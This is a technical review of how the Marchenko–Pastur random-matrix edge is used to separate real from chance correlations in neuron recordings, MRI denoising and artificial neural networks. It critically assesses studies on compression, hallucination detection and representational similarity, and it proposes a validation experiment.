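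To check for false alarms, Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues simulated networks with no assemblies. Nearly all the eigenvalues fell within the predicted band, as long as there were more bins than neurons. With fewer bins than neurons, some eigenvalues are exactly zero and fall below the band, but they cannot be mistaken for assemblies because assemblies produce eigenvalues above it.

The more serious limitation is that each simulated neuron's count in a bin was independent of its earlier counts, as the law assumes. Real neurons can fire faster for seconds or minutes at a time, for example while an animal is running, so the rate of false alarms may not be as low in real recordings.

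### Assemblies that share neurons

Eigenvectors are always at right angles to each other, but the patterns of two assemblies that share neurons are not. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues simulated two assemblies of five neurons with two neurons in common. When two such assemblies are equally strong, the first eigenvector is proportional to the sum of their patterns and the second to the difference. Both eigenvectors then respond when either assembly is active, so neither tracks a single assembly.

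Together, the outlier eigenvectors still contain information about which neurons belong to each assembly. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues grouped neurons that had similar weights across all of these eigenvectors, and recovered the members of three overlapping assemblies in a simulated network. In a recording of 56 neurons from a rat exploring new objects, the method found three assemblies, two of which included neurons from both the hippocampus and the part of the cortex that processes touch. There was no independent way to check these assemblies.

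Later versions replace the grouping step with independent component analysis, which finds combinations of the outlier patterns whose strengths over time are as independent as possible. These combinations don't have to be at right angles. The edge still determines how many assemblies the analysis looks for, so an edge that is too low can produce false assemblies.

### Slow calcium signals

Calcium imaging records many neurons at once by filming an indicator that glows when they fire. The glow fades slowly, so successive samples resemble each other. Mölter and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating recordings with known assemblies. Their standard simulation had 469 neurons and ten assemblies averaging 16 members. It simulated an hour of recording at two samples per second, and the indicator's glow halved every second.

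With 7,200 samples, the nominal edge is 1.58. But a glow that halves every second gives neighbouring samples a correlation of about 0.71, and under the theory of correlated samples, the true edge for unrelated neurons is then near 2.18. Patterns with eigenvalues between 1.58 and 2.18 could easily be due to chance.

Mölter and colleagues compared independent component analysis (ICA) with Promax for extracting assemblies from the outlier patterns. Promax is a rotation that concentrates each pattern's weights on fewer neurons and lets the patterns overlap. They ran each method with the theoretical Marchenko–Pastur edge (MP) and with an edge from circular shifts (CS).

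| Method | Edge | Assemblies found in simulations | Assemblies found in zebrafish (8 to 11 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promax-MP | Theoretical | Usually too many | 16 |
| Promax-CS | Circular shifts | About right, but too few in large populations | 5 |
| ICA-MP | Theoretical, plus a test of the weights | About right | 2 |
| ICA-CS | Circular shifts | About right | 5 |

Promax-MP found more false assemblies when the fluorescence faded more slowly and when Mölter and colleagues sampled the same signal more often. Extra samples of a slow signal add little information, but they lower the nominal edge as much as independent samples would. Promax-MP included a Tracy–Widom correction for finite data, but the correction raised the edge by only about a hundredth here, far too little to compensate.

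According to the methods section, ICA-MP stayed accurate under the same conditions because it included a test that Promax-MP lacked. The theoretical edge let false patterns through in ICA-MP too, but Mölter and colleagues noticed that no neuron had a particularly large weight in them. They therefore added a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from a bell curve, and discarded patterns whose weights followed the curve too closely.

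Promax-MP and Promax-CS differ only in their edge, so comparing them shows most directly that the theoretical edge was too low. The ICA-MP results show that a second test can compensate for the low edge and runs much faster than circular shifts. Laloux and colleagues relied on the same property of noise eigenvectors in finance.

The second test also has a weakness. Mölter and colleagues set its significance level, 10⁻¹⁰, by trial and error, and a pattern must depart further from the bell curve to reach that level when there are fewer neurons. The zebrafish recording had 160 neurons, so the required departure was about 1.7 times as large as in the standard simulation. This may be why ICA-MP found only two assemblies there.

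In that recording, the fish saw spots of light at 11 positions, 20 times each, and the average responses suggested between 8 and 11 assemblies. Circular shifts did not recover them all either. A method that groups moments with similar activity instead of correlating neurons came closest. It found eight assemblies but took 10 to 1,000 times as long to run as the other methods.

### The plain formula in current use

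Many studies of spikes still use the plain edge. Sauer, Bartos and Capogna (2022), in *Disrupted-in-schizophrenia-1 is required for normal pyramidal cell–interneuron communication*, applied it to spike counts in 25-millisecond bins and then ran independent component analysis. They found 113 assemblies in six normal mice and 122 in six mice with a mutation in a gene linked to schizophrenia, about one for every five neurons in both groups. The assemblies were more strongly active in the mutant mice.

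Sauer and colleagues support the method by reporting that neurons with large weights in the same assembly fired together more than other neurons did. This is weak support if the correlations and the weights come from the same data, because chance patterns would also pass the check. The comparison between the two groups of mice is less vulnerable to chance patterns, since an edge that is slightly too low should affect both groups in much the same way.

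Shin, Satchell and colleagues (2026), in *REM sleep prefrontal high-frequency oscillation chains*, used the formula (1 + √q)² to set the edge for neural activity recorded while rats learned a maze and divided into 20-millisecond bins. They then used independent component analysis to separate the assemblies and measured how strongly each one recurred in sleep. They used circular shifts in a separate test of whether an assembly's activity depended on the rat's position in the maze.

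Each maze session lasted 15 to 20 minutes, or about 50,000 bins, and the recordings averaged about 115 prefrontal neurons per rat, so the nominal edge is about 1.1. Spikes are much briefer than calcium signals, so similarity between neighbouring bins probably moves the edge less than in the simulations by Mölter and colleagues. But such a low edge makes the method very sensitive to shared influences. Running speed could produce an outlier by giving each pair of the 115 neurons a correlation of only about 0.0005. Shin and colleagues compared the same assemblies in sleep before and after the maze, which is a better test of whether learning strengthened them than counting outliers.

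### Removing scanner noise from MRI

In MRI, researchers use the method to produce a cleaner image rather than a list of patterns. It suits scans that measure the same tissue many times under different settings. Diffusion MRI, for example, measures how water moves through the brain in many directions, which helps researchers trace nerve fibres. Measurements from neighbouring points tend to follow a few common patterns, while the scanner's noise spreads over all possible patterns.

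To denoise an MRI image, an analyst takes a small block of it and makes a table of its voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and measurements. The measurements correspond to neurons and the voxels to samples. The analyst computes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, sets the patterns that appear to be noise to zero because their variance is unwanted, and rebuilds the image from the rest. An analyst cleaning a correlation matrix would instead replace the bulk eigenvalues with their average.

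MRI data are not standardised, so the analyst needs to know the noise variance σ² to place the edge. The standard method, Marchenko–Pastur PCA, estimates it from the spectrum, as Henriques, Ianuş and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient PCA denoising of spatially correlated redundant MRI data*, explain. If only noise is left, two quantities should both equal σ²: the average of the remaining eigenvalues and

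(λmax − λmin) / (4√(C/M))

where C is the number of remaining eigenvalues, M is the number of voxels, and λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest remaining eigenvalues. The second quantity uses the width of the Marchenko–Pastur band. Eigenvalues that contain signal stretch this width, which makes the second quantity larger than the average. The method therefore removes the largest eigenvalues one at a time from the set it is testing until the average is at least as large. It treats the eigenvalues still in the set as noise and those it removed as signal.

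### When the noise is correlated between voxels

Scanners often fill in missing measurements or interpolate between them when they construct an image. This spreads the same noise over neighbouring voxels and widens the band of noise eigenvalues. The noise estimate based on that width is then too high even when only noise is left, so the method keeps removing eigenvalues from the set it treats as noise and classifies most of the noise as signal. The denoised image therefore looks almost the same as the original.

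Henriques and colleagues tested the standard method on a simulated image with 8 signal patterns and 102 noise patterns. It classified every pattern correctly when the noise was independent, but recognised only a few of the noise patterns when the noise was correlated.

Their solution was to measure the noise variance separately, by repeating the same scan and calculating how much each voxel changed. They tested two ways of using the measurement:

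- General PCA treats as many of the smallest eigenvalues as possible as noise, as long as their average does not exceed the measured variance. Correlation between voxels spreads the noise eigenvalues out but does not change their average, so the rule does not depend on the shape of the band.
- Threshold PCA places the ordinary upper edge at σ²(1 + √q)², using the measured variance for σ². It ignores the widening of the band, so some noise can pass.

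In the simulation with correlated noise, General PCA classified every pattern correctly, but Threshold PCA kept two noise patterns. The table shows approximately how many patterns each method kept in real diffusion scans with correlated noise.

| Scan | Total patterns | Standard method | Measured noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved mouse brain | 110 | More than 40 | About 10 |
| Living human brain | 167 | More than 30 | Fewer than 20 |

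Keeping fewer patterns is an improvement only if the discarded ones were noise. Henriques and colleagues checked this in the mouse brain in two ways. First, they made another scan with settings that reduced the correlation between voxels, and in that scan all three methods kept about ten patterns in most of the brain. Second, they repeated the correlated scan with ten times as much averaging and used the result as a reference. The two new methods produced maps of tissue properties that were closer to this reference than the standard method's maps.

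The scan of one human volunteer was harder to denoise. Pulsing blood and fluid made the repeated scans differ near the brain's edges and its fluid-filled cavities, so the measured noise variance there was probably too high. General PCA then removed some real signal. It is sensitive to this error because adding one moderately large signal eigenvalue to a hundred noise eigenvalues hardly changes their average. Threshold PCA preserved the signal better. The loss was hard to see because what General PCA removed still looked like random noise. Henriques and colleagues therefore recommend checking the tissue measurements or testing whether the removed part follows a bell curve.

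### Calculating or simulating the noise

Other MRI researchers correct the edge for correlated noise. In *Complex diffusion-weighted image estimation via matrix recovery under general noise models* (2019), Cordero-Grande, Christiaens and colleagues start from the thermal noise in the scanner's receivers, which follows a known physical law, and measure how it is correlated between receivers. Because the steps that turn the raw signal into an image are linear, the researchers can calculate exactly how the noise is correlated between voxels in each block.

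This works only before the scanner converts the signal to image brightness values. That conversion is nonlinear and makes the noise depend on the strength of the signal. Cordero-Grande and colleagues therefore use the original complex-valued data. They also shrink the patterns that remain, as nonlinear shrinkage does for correlation matrices.

Their model allows the correlation between voxels to differ between groups of measurements, as happens when the scanner alternates between ways of encoding the image. This resembles a recording that mixes fast and slow neurons, except that MRI researchers can calculate the correlations from the scanner's settings.

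A simpler option is to simulate a scan that contains only noise. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Enhanced 2D Spiral Cine DENSE MRI Using Low‐Rank Denoising* for scans that measure how the heart muscle deforms. They passed ten sets of random numbers through the same processing as the real scans and measured how far the noise band moved. They then used the smallest eigenvalue of each real block to set the noise level. The simulations took about nine minutes, but researchers can reuse the results for scans with the same settings.

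Denoising raised the median apparent signal-to-noise ratio in 36 people from 41.3 to 58.4. This ratio is the average brightness of the heart muscle divided by the variation in the background. Any method that smooths the background raises it, so the increase does not show that the heart's signal survived intact. Shih and colleagues made a more informative comparison in ten healthy volunteers, between sharper, noisier scans and standard scans of the same hearts. The measured deformation differed between the two by an average of 0.027 before they denoised the sharper scans and 0.008 afterward, and the range of disagreement narrowed by more than 40%.

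### Why the method suits MRI better

MRI researchers can define noise without reference to the brain. Thermal noise comes from the scanner, so they can measure it in repeated scans, calculate how processing changes it, or simulate it. They can also average many scans into a reference image and check whether denoising brings a single scan closer to it.

In recordings of neurons, the noise consists of chance coincidences in the activity that researchers want to study. Removing the physical noise that a calcium camera adds would not remove these coincidences. Researchers also cannot record the same neurons without their real correlations. The closest equivalent to a noise-only scan is to circularly shift each neuron's activity in time, which requires the activity to be stationary.

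The advantage of MRI also depends on the question. Henriques and colleagues list functional MRI, which follows brain activity over time, among the method's uses. Researchers often use such scans to find regions whose activity rises and falls together. Denoising can remove the scanner's thermal noise, but head movements, breathing and heartbeats affect many voxels at once. They produce strong shared patterns that exceed the edge, so the method would keep them as signal. Reducing the independent noise that dilutes these confounded correlations could even make them stronger.

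## The record in artificial neural networks

Random-matrix denoising should be easiest to test in artificial networks, because researchers can read every neuron, run as much text as they need, and change any activation to see its effect. But most studies so far use the Marchenko–Pastur law to build something, such as a smaller network or a detector of false answers, and then measure how well it performs. Good performance is only indirect evidence that the law's upper edge separates real correlations from chance ones.

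### Compressing a network at the edge

RMT-KD, the compression method of Ettori and colleagues, is the most direct use of the edge on activations:

1. Train the network until its accuracy on validation data passes a set level.
2. Run 10% of the training data through it and compute the covariance matrix of one layer's activations.
3. Estimate the noise variance σ² and place the edge at σ²(1 + √q)².
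4. Project the activations onto the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed the edge, and make the later layers narrower to match.
5. Retrain the smaller network on the original task, while also training it to match the outputs of the network before the cut.
6. Repeat with other layers until the network is small enough or accuracy falls too far.

Ettori and colleagues tried this on two sizes of BERT, a language model, and on ResNet-50, an image classifier. The BERT figures are averages over three language tasks.

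| Network | Parameters removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 80.9% | +1.8% |
| BERT-tiny | 58.8% | +1.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 47.7% | +0.7% |

The paper's accuracy figures are inconsistent. Its abstract reports a 2% loss at up to 80% compression, while its text puts accuracy within two to three percentage points of the original. Even a three-point loss is a good result for a network cut to a fifth of its original size. The result suggests that BERT-base needs only a small part of its width for these tasks, but not that the discarded directions were noise.

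One problem is the adjustable quantile that sets the starting value of σ², by default the median. An edge computed from the median always lies above the median, so at least half of the directions always count as noise, even with unlimited data, when there is no sampling noise. A later step adjusts σ² to fit the spectrum, but the starting quantile still controls how much the method removes. Accuracy falls sharply at high quantiles, so the method must be discarding information there that retraining cannot restore.

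More data could have helped to settle the question. One of the language tasks, SST-2, has about 67,000 training sentences, and BERT-base has 768 activations per layer. If each sentence supplies one sample, using 10% of the sentences gives q = 0.11 and an edge of 1.79σ², while using all of them lowers the edge to 1.23σ². Any directions that emerged from the bulk as the edge fell would have been real ones that the smaller sample had hidden. Kwapień and colleagues ran this kind of test on stock returns.

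Retraining after each cut hides some of the damage, because the remaining weights adapt to labelled data and may learn to supply whatever the discarded directions contributed. High accuracy after retraining therefore does not show that those directions carried no information. Accuracy measured after the cut but before retraining would be more informative.

The comparisons with other methods do not isolate the effect of the edge either. Those methods also train a small network to imitate a larger one, and they removed only 40% to 48% of BERT-base's parameters. Ettori and colleagues do not report using ordinary principal component analysis to make a cut of the same size. Within a single layer, such a cut would keep the same directions, because RMT-KD also keeps the top principal components and uses the edge only to decide how many. A useful comparison would therefore divide the same total number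 of components among the layers by a simpler rule, such as a fixed share of the variance in each, and retrain in the same way. Comparing RMT-KD with randomly chosen directions would also show how much retraining achieves by itself.

Another reason for doubt is that some spectra decline gradually, and Forner and colleagues showed that a gradual decline leaves no obvious place to cut. In BERT's embedding layer, Ettori and colleagues found most eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers. In deeper layers the eigenvalues declined more smoothly, and a larger share exceeded the edge. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, had already found that the activation spectra of an image network roughly follow a power law, with large deviations in the later layers.

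### Removing directions without retraining

Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, studied CLIP and SigLIP, two families of models that turn images and captions into comparable vectors. They computed covariance matrices from about 1.4 million images and a million captions, and removed the directions with the smallest eigenvalues without retraining the models. They measured how often the correct label for a photograph was among a model's five best guesses. As a control, they removed the same number of directions at random, 500 times.

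| Model | Directions removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 185 of 768 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

The low-variance directions were nearly useless for this task, and Grzywaczewski and colleagues call them noise. They are not a product of chance, though, because with over a million samples q is about 0.001 or less, and chance hardly affects the eigenvalues. The cut-off was a sharp bend in the spectrum, not the random-matrix edge.

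The directions also recurred in different data. When Grzywaczewski and colleagues computed a separate covariance matrix for each class of photograph, the lowest directions for CLIP ViT-L/14 had an average squared overlap of more than 90% with the directions they had removed. Two random sets of 164 directions would have an overlap of about 21%. Some directions had recognisable content, since most of the images with the strongest activity along them were placeholders for pictures that were no longer available.

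A correlation can be real and still contribute nothing to a particular task. Accuracy after discarding directions therefore measures whether those directions were useful, not whether they arose by chance.

### A warning from weight matrices

A direction in the bulk can also be useful. The evidence comes from weight matrices, the tables of learned numbers that connect a network's layers. A singular value measures how strongly such a matrix amplifies one pattern of inputs, and its square corresponds to an eigenvalue. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, so the squared singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Training pushes some of them above the law's upper edge and, in some matrices, others below its lower edge.

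In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) sorted the singular values of each matrix by size, divided them into ten equal groups and set one group at a time to zero. They measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts text less well. In Pythia, removing the largest tenth raised perplexity greatly, as expected. But in the matrices that lead into and out of the neurons of each block, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle.

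The timing of the cut also mattered. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, training it further on yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning had little effect on the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. RMT-KD retrains after every cut, so its results resemble the first case and provide little evidence about the second.

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) made similar cuts in attention matrices, which control how a model moves information between tokens. They scored the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing would score 25%.

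| Model | Singular values removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All outliers | 63% | 27% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | As many from the bulk as there are outliers | 46% | 33% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | The same, in the value matrices only | 66% | 25% |

The first two rows suggest that the outliers matter more than the bulk, but the comparison is loose. The cuts were made in different models, and outliers are by definition larger than bulk values, so removing the same number of each takes more out of the matrix when they are outliers. The third row is the clearest warning against discarding the bulk. The value matrices determine what information a token passes on, and removing about a fifth of their singular values, all from the bulk, reduced the model to guessing. Dewage and colleagues conclude that "the bulk is not purely noise".

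These results on weight matrices do not transfer directly to activations, because researchers know every weight exactly and do not estimate it from samples. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the random values that the weights had before training, so the bulk consists of whatever training left looking random, whereas for activations the law describes only the error from a limited number of samples. A useful direction in the bulk of a weight matrix therefore does not show that the bulk of an activation matrix contains real correlations.

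The two kinds of matrix are related, though. Staats and colleagues compared the input patterns of the weight matrices with the eigenvectors of the activations that enter them. In one BERT matrix, patterns above and below the Marchenko–Pastur band had unsquared overlaps above 0.5 with their best-matching eigenvector, compared with about 0.12 for a random direction. Overlaps were considerably lower inside the band. The law therefore helped locate some of the learned structure in the weights, but not all of it, since removing bulk values also caused damage.

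### Detecting hallucinations from 30 tokens

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Marchenko–Pastur law to help detect hallucinations, which are answers a language model makes up. While the model writes, EigenTrack collects the activations of several layers over the most recent tokens and computes the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. It summarises these eigenvalues with 22 statistics, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the distance of the eigenvalue distribution from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small neural network tracks these statistics over time and learns from labelled examples to recognise hallucinated answers.

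The usual score for such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random factual one. On a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, EigenTrack scored 0.894. The next best method, LapEigvals, which uses the spectra of attention maps, scored 0.871.

Ettori used windows of 30 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a window contains far fewer samples (tokens) than variables (activations). The table treats the tokens as independent and each activation as having variance one.

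| Layers monitored | Activations per token | q | Band of nonzero noise eigenvalues | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 137 | 114 to 161 | 12.7 |
| 8 | 32,768 | 1,092 | 1,027 to 1,159 | 34 |
| 32 | 131,072 | 4,369 | 4,238 to 4,502 | 67 |

A single window therefore contains very little information about which neurons are correlated. With one layer, at least 4,066 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are zero, and a group of 100 neurons would need mutual correlations of about 0.12 to produce an outlier. The nonzero eigenvalues match those of the 30 × 30 table of similarities between tokens, so EigenTrack's statistics describe how closely the last 30 tokens resemble one another as much as they describe the neurons.

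Tokens in real text resemble one another. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the average similarity between activation vectors at two positions in a text and found that, in the language model Gemma 2 9B, it declined more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Ettori and colleagues argue that the law is a good approximation because the model rescales each token's activations to a standard mean and variance. Rescaling does not make neighbouring tokens independent, so a spectrum can be far from the law even if no two neurons are correlated in the population.

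EigenTrack can still be useful, because a detector needs only a statistic that tends to differ between factual and hallucinated answers. The distance from the law could differ between them even if the edge misclassified every direction. EigenTrack never labels a direction as signal or noise, so we cannot judge from its accuracy whether such labels would be correct. Its accuracy declined slowly as the window grew, although a longer window gives a better estimate of the covariance matrix.

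How much random-matrix theory contributes to the score is also unclear. The most predictive sets of three statistics tended to include the distance from the law, but the best set scored only 0.789 on the same LLaMA model. Ettori and colleagues do not report how the full detector performs without that distance. In a separate test of spotting legal questions among general ones, EigenTrack scored 0.924. ODIN, an older method that uses no random-matrix theory and no labelled examples of legal questions, scored 0.921.

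The hallucinations were also partly artificial. Ettori and colleagues produced them by giving the model a passage with an unrelated question, and used another language model to check the answers. The detector may have learned to recognise mismatched questions rather than made-up answers in general.

The same group's defence against attacks is no better a test of the Marchenko–Pastur edge. In *EigenShield*, Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2025) try to protect image-reading models against pictures altered to provoke harmful responses. They find the directions above the Marchenko–Pastur bulk, score each for stability across subsets of the data, and use the most stable 75% to set a new threshold. They then project the image onto the directions that pass it. Darabi and colleagues report far fewer successful attacks, but they chose 75% after trying values from 50% to 90%. The defence would also work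 if it removed a real pattern that attackers exploit, so its success doesn't show that the removed directions were noise.

### Comparing representations from a few neurons

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) tests the theory more directly. Neuroscientists often compare a brain area with an artificial network by showing both the same images and checking whether images that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. They can read the whole artificial network but record only a small share of the brain area's neurons. Kang and colleagues show that recording so few neurons makes the two look less similar than they are.

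Here the images are fixed and the neurons are sampled, so the relevant ratio is the number of images divided by the number of recorded neurons. With few neurons, the eigenvectors of the image-by-image similarity matrix tilt away from those of the full population and match the other network's eigenvectors less well. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues tilt the most.

If M̃ contains the squared overlaps between the brain's true patterns and the network's patterns, and Q the squared overlaps between the brain's sample patterns and its true ones, the expected result of a recording is

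M = QM̃

The correction works backwards from M to M̃:

1. Assume that the population eigenvalues follow a power law, and find the exponent that best explains the sample eigenvalues.
2. Calculate Q from these eigenvalues with the theory behind the Ledoit–Péché formula.
3. Search for the M̃ that best reproduces the measured M, keeping every entry between 0 and 1.

Kang and colleagues first checked the predicted overlaps on ResNet-18, a trained image classifier for which the full population of neurons is available, and the predictions closely matched the actual overlaps. They then simulated two identical populations, so the true similarity was exactly 1. With only about 20 neurons, the measured similarity was far too low, but the corrected value was close to 1.

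Sampling can reverse the ranking of models by their similarity to the brain. In a simulation with 200 images and 30 neurons, the model that was truly more similar to the brain appeared less similar than another because it shared the brain's weaker patterns. Kang and colleagues also applied the correction to 20 of 103 neurons recorded from V2, an area of the primate visual cortex. The corrected similarities were consistently higher than the raw ones. The true values are unknown, so this result illustrates the correction but can't confirm that it is accurate.

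The ResNet-18 test is good evidence that the theory can handle the uneven spectrum of a trained network. It is weaker evidence that the theory works on real samples, because Kang and colleagues built each simulated recording from random mixtures of all the neurons, with independent Gaussian weights, instead of selecting individual neurons. The samples therefore met the theory's assumptions by design. Tokens of text violate those assumptions because they depend on each other and many neurons are inactive on most of them.

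Chance also distorts simpler summaries of a spectrum. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations occupies, is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 unrelated neurons it should be 1,000, but the estimate from 4,000 samples is about 800. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) provides a correction for this bias.

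### Studies of correlated neurons

None of this work examines which individual neurons are correlated. Several recent studies of language models do, but with other methods. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examines neurons that respond to semantic roles, such as who performed an action. Pairs of neurons that responded to the same role had an average correlation of about 0.24, compared with about 0.10 for pairs whose neurons responded to different roles. Chance correlations are as often negative as positive, so they are unlikely to explain an average of 0.10 over many pairs. A signal common to all the neurons is a more likely explanation, and denoising would keep that signal.

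Chance correlations are a greater concern in *Emergent Specialization* (2025), which studies neurons that affect the prediction of rare tokens. It converts their raw correlations into distances and groups the neurons by hierarchical clustering. This procedure can produce a tree of clusters even from unrelated neurons, so the clusters need to be compared with shuffled data. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) treats neuron outputs like brain-scan signals and divides them into networks by independent component analysis, but does not use the random-matrix edge to choose the number of components.

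The closest thing to a check on held-out text comes from work on compression. *GlowQ* (2026) uses the covariance matrix of a layer's inputs to correct the errors caused by storing a model's weights at low precision. Slight linear shrinkage of this matrix lowered perplexity on a standard set of texts by only about 0.01 on average. The strongest patterns stood out so clearly that a few dozen text sequences were enough to estimate them, which left little for shrinkage to improve. The test measured the compressed model's predictions, not whether any particular correlation was real.

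As of December 2026, no published study appears to have clipped the correlations between neurons in an artificial network and then checked the surviving correlations on held-out text or by intervention.

### The missing experiment

Such a study would need realistic activations whose true correlations are known. Language models can provide these in a way that brains do not, because a researcher can record each neuron's activations on a different text.

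Suppose a researcher runs 100,000 passages of 100 tokens, each from a different document, through a model and stores the activations of 1,000 neurons from one layer. To build a data set without real correlations, the researcher separately draws 40 random passages for each neuron and joins that neuron's activations end to end. This gives 4,000 samples, as in the running example. Each neuron keeps its sparsity, extreme values and persistence from token to token, but no two neurons' activations come from the same text. Subtracting each neuron's average at each position in the passage removes the correlations that position alone would cause.

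The researcher can then plant groups of known size and strength. If s is a shared signal with variance one, replacing the standardised activation yᵢ of each member with

√(1 − ρ) yᵢ + √ρ s

gives every pair in the group a correlation of ρ. The signal should also be realistic, so s can be the activity of another neuron on further passages, either one that changes with every token or one that follows the subject of a document. The last column of the table gives the prediction for independent samples with moderate tails.

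| Planted group | Population eigenvalue (threshold 1.5) | What clipping should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Keep nothing |
| 100 neurons, ρ = 0.01 | 1.99 | Find the group |
| 100 neurons, ρ = 0.005 | 1.495 | Miss it narrowly |
| 5 neurons, ρ = 0.1 | 1.4 | Miss it, although a pairwise test would succeed |

On each data set, the researcher would compare the theoretical edge, with a Tracy–Widom margin, against edges from circular shifts and from shuffled passages. The comparison would also include a pairwise cut-off and a check on fresh passages.

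The false-positive rate is the share of data sets without planted groups in which a method keeps at least one pattern. If the intended rate is 5%, 400 data sets are enough to estimate it to within about two percentage points. The false-negative rate is the share of planted groups that a method misses. Because eigenvectors can mix two groups, a group could count as found if the retained patterns together contain at least half of the planted pattern's squared length. For each group found, the researcher should also count the members the method leaves out and the nonmembers it includes.

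Repeating the test with 4,000 single tokens, each from a different document, would separate the two main threats to the theoretical edge, which are dependence between tokens and sparse, heavy-tailed activations. These samples would be independent, but their activations would be as sparse and heavy-tailed as before. If the edge works on single tokens but fails on passages, dependence is the cause, and sampling one token per document is a simple fix. If it fails on both, the distribution of the activations is at least part of the problem. Cagnetta and Acevedo's findings suggest that the results will differ between early and deep layers, so the experiment should include both.

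Tokens on which all the neurons are extreme at once can create false outliers. Giving each neuron its own text removes these tokens, but a second kind of data set would keep them. The researcher leaves the neurons on the same text and centres their activations. Then, for each neuron separately, the researcher picks a random half of the passages and reverses the sign of the neuron's activations there. This makes the expected correlation between any two neurons zero but preserves the size of every centred activation.

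Planted groups are simpler than the groups a network learns. A test of intermediate difficulty could use the artificial language on which Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a small model. Fixed rules generate each 32-token sentence from a tree of hidden variables, each of which governs 2, 4, 8 or more neighbouring tokens. Researchers know the value of every hidden variable, so they can work out which neurons encode the same one and check whether clipping groups them together. In one layer of that model, the persistence of the known variables explained between 55% and 95% of the similarity between tokens, so the dependence is of a realistic kind and its source is largely known.

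The last step is to clip the correlations among neurons in a real language model and test the results on new documents. The cleaned matrix should predict the correlations in those documents better than the raw matrix or one cleaned with an edge estimated from shuffled data. For each group of neurons that survives, the researcher could also fix its neurons at their average activations, without retraining the model, and measure how much worse the model predicts text on which the group is usually active. Groups of unrelated neurons with the same size, variance and firing frequency would serve as controls.

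This intervention tests whether the group has a shared function, not whether its members affect each other. When the text is fixed, neurons in the same layer of a standard language model cannot affect each other, because the model computes them in parallel from the layers below. Any real correlation between them therefore comes from a shared cause.
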